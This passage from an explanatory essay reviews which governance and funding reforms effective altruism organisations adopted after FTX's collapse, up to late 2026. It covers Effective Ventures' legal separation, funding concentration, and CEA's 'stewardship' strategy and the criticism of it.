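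Her proposal on funding is much easier to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to detect fraud. An organisation that has halved its dependence on one donor is more likely to survive if that donor fails. Diversification would also have made it easier to decline FTX's money.

### What organisations changed

In 2023 a small project examined possible reforms. One organiser read nearly all the Forum's posts and comments about reform from the previous year, and another had compiled a long list of ideas for Open Philanthropy. They consulted leaders, outsiders and specialists in fields such as whistleblowing, and gathered about a dozen people in an online workspace. The project took on a few reforms but concluded that most of those it considered were too large for it. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads out Forum posts, carried the project's account.

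Effective Ventures could act on its own, and in December 2023 it announced that all its projects would become separate legal bodies. MacAskill had predicted that about half would leave. Robinson, who then ran its American charity, also published an account of the reforms it made after FTX. Legal separation protects one project from another's debts and gives each its own trustees. It does less to make their judgement independent when they share directors and a main funder, as 80,000 Hours and CEA did.

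The results up to late 2026 are mixed:

| Proposal | Adopted? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Move projects out of Effective Ventures | Largely | It announced the separation in 2023, and 80,000 Hours completed its move in May 2025 |
| Change boards and leaders | Partly | CEA has a new chief executive and 80,000 Hours has new boards, but both drew on the existing network |
| Rename or divide CEA, and rename the Forum | No | Both keep their names, and CEA has taken on a larger role |
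| Let members elect the movement's leaders | Only in some national groups | Norway's members elect their board, but no election covers the whole movement |
| Protect whistleblowers | Unclear | The 2023 project consulted specialists, which falls short of a working scheme |
| Disclose conflicts of interest | Unevenly | In March 2026 METR had a rule on gifts from AI companies' staff, while several similar groups had published none |
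| Allow independent scrutiny | Partly | Effective Ventures commissioned a law firm to investigate its links with FTX, but published only one conclusion |
| Break up the largest funder by January 2026 | No | Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and stayed one organisation |
| Make funding decisions collectively by 2028 | Not at the main funder | Three investigators evaluated its technical AI safety grants in 2025 |
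| Halve reliance on EA funders by 2028 | Not by early 2025 in much of AI safety | Many organisations still got about 80 percent of their budgets from Good Ventures |

The reforms that went furthest were ones a single board could carry out. Effective Ventures could decide to separate its projects, but no organisation could introduce elections for the whole movement, and the main funder had little reason to break itself up. This supports MacAskill's warning about demands that nobody in particular has to meet. It also supports Plant's view, because the people who could have made the larger changes would have lost power by making them.

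CEA's new chief executive, Zachary Robinson, was one of the 17 senior figures MacAskill had listed. Somebody who knew the organisations well may have been best placed to repair them, but replacing one insider with another does little to bring in the outside views that Cremer and ConcernedEAs wanted.

It is hard to say how much the concentration of money has changed. MacAskill's figure of 70 percent covered money for building the movement, while Benjamin Todd's later estimate of more than half covered philanthropy for AI safety, so the difference between them doesn't show a decline. Other donors now give more through Coefficient, and Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give far more than that. An organisation that replaced half its Good Ventures money with donations from Anthropic's founders and staff would depend less on a single foundation, but it would still not meet the proposal in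 *Doing EA Better*, which also asked organisations to rely less on technology billionaires.

### Stewardship and the claim that nobody leads

While CEA's legal structure became less centralised, the organisation began to claim more responsibility for the movement. Robinson's first statement of his approach, *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, said that effective altruism is larger than any one cause, including AI safety. *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, went further and said that CEA should play a leading role in "steering, supporting and coordinating the community". It added that stewardship isn't ownership and that CEA didn't want to be the only leader. CEA had started 2024 with 34 staff, and during that year it hired more than 20 people and cut its costs by a quarter.

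A CEA staff member explained that it had previously focused on providing services and now intended to be more active in setting the movement's direction, for example in how it ran the Forum. This departs from MacAskill's preference for services without control, though he had said he would be interested to see a new head of CEA try more centralisation if that person could win enough support.

The Centre for Effective Altruism made the change because it believed that after FTX the movement risked a downward spiral in which people left, activity fell and more people left. It aimed to restore growth and make it last. A movement may not recover from a decline if nobody in it feels responsible for stopping the decline.

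The main challenge came in May 2026 with *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026). hbesceli accepted that the movement needs a steward but thought CEA was steering it the wrong way. He or she argued that effective altruism had become more ideological and less interested in the truth, that community building aimed at growth was a large part of the problem, and that a steward should first ask whether the movement lives by its own principles. The post scored 312 points on the Forum, so the criticism clearly had support, though we can't tell from the score how many members agreed.

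Fast growth could well increase deference, because newcomers have had less time to form their own views. If a community grows by 25 percent a year and nobody leaves, people who joined in the past three years make up 49 percent of it. Newcomers can also bring knowledge and doubts that older members lack, but only if the introductory courses and conferences encourage them to use both.

In November 2026, an AFP report in the Khaleej Times stated that effective altruism had no leader or spokesperson, and that CEA supported the movement without directing it. The first claim is correct in the legal sense that Plant described, since nobody can give orders to the whole movement. The second is hard to reconcile with CEA's strategy. CEA can't make independent groups follow its plans, but it runs the main conferences and the Forum, helps to pay for local groups, and has said that it intends to steer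 the movement. A newcomer who hears that nobody leads may not realise how much CEA's choices affect what they read and whom they meet.
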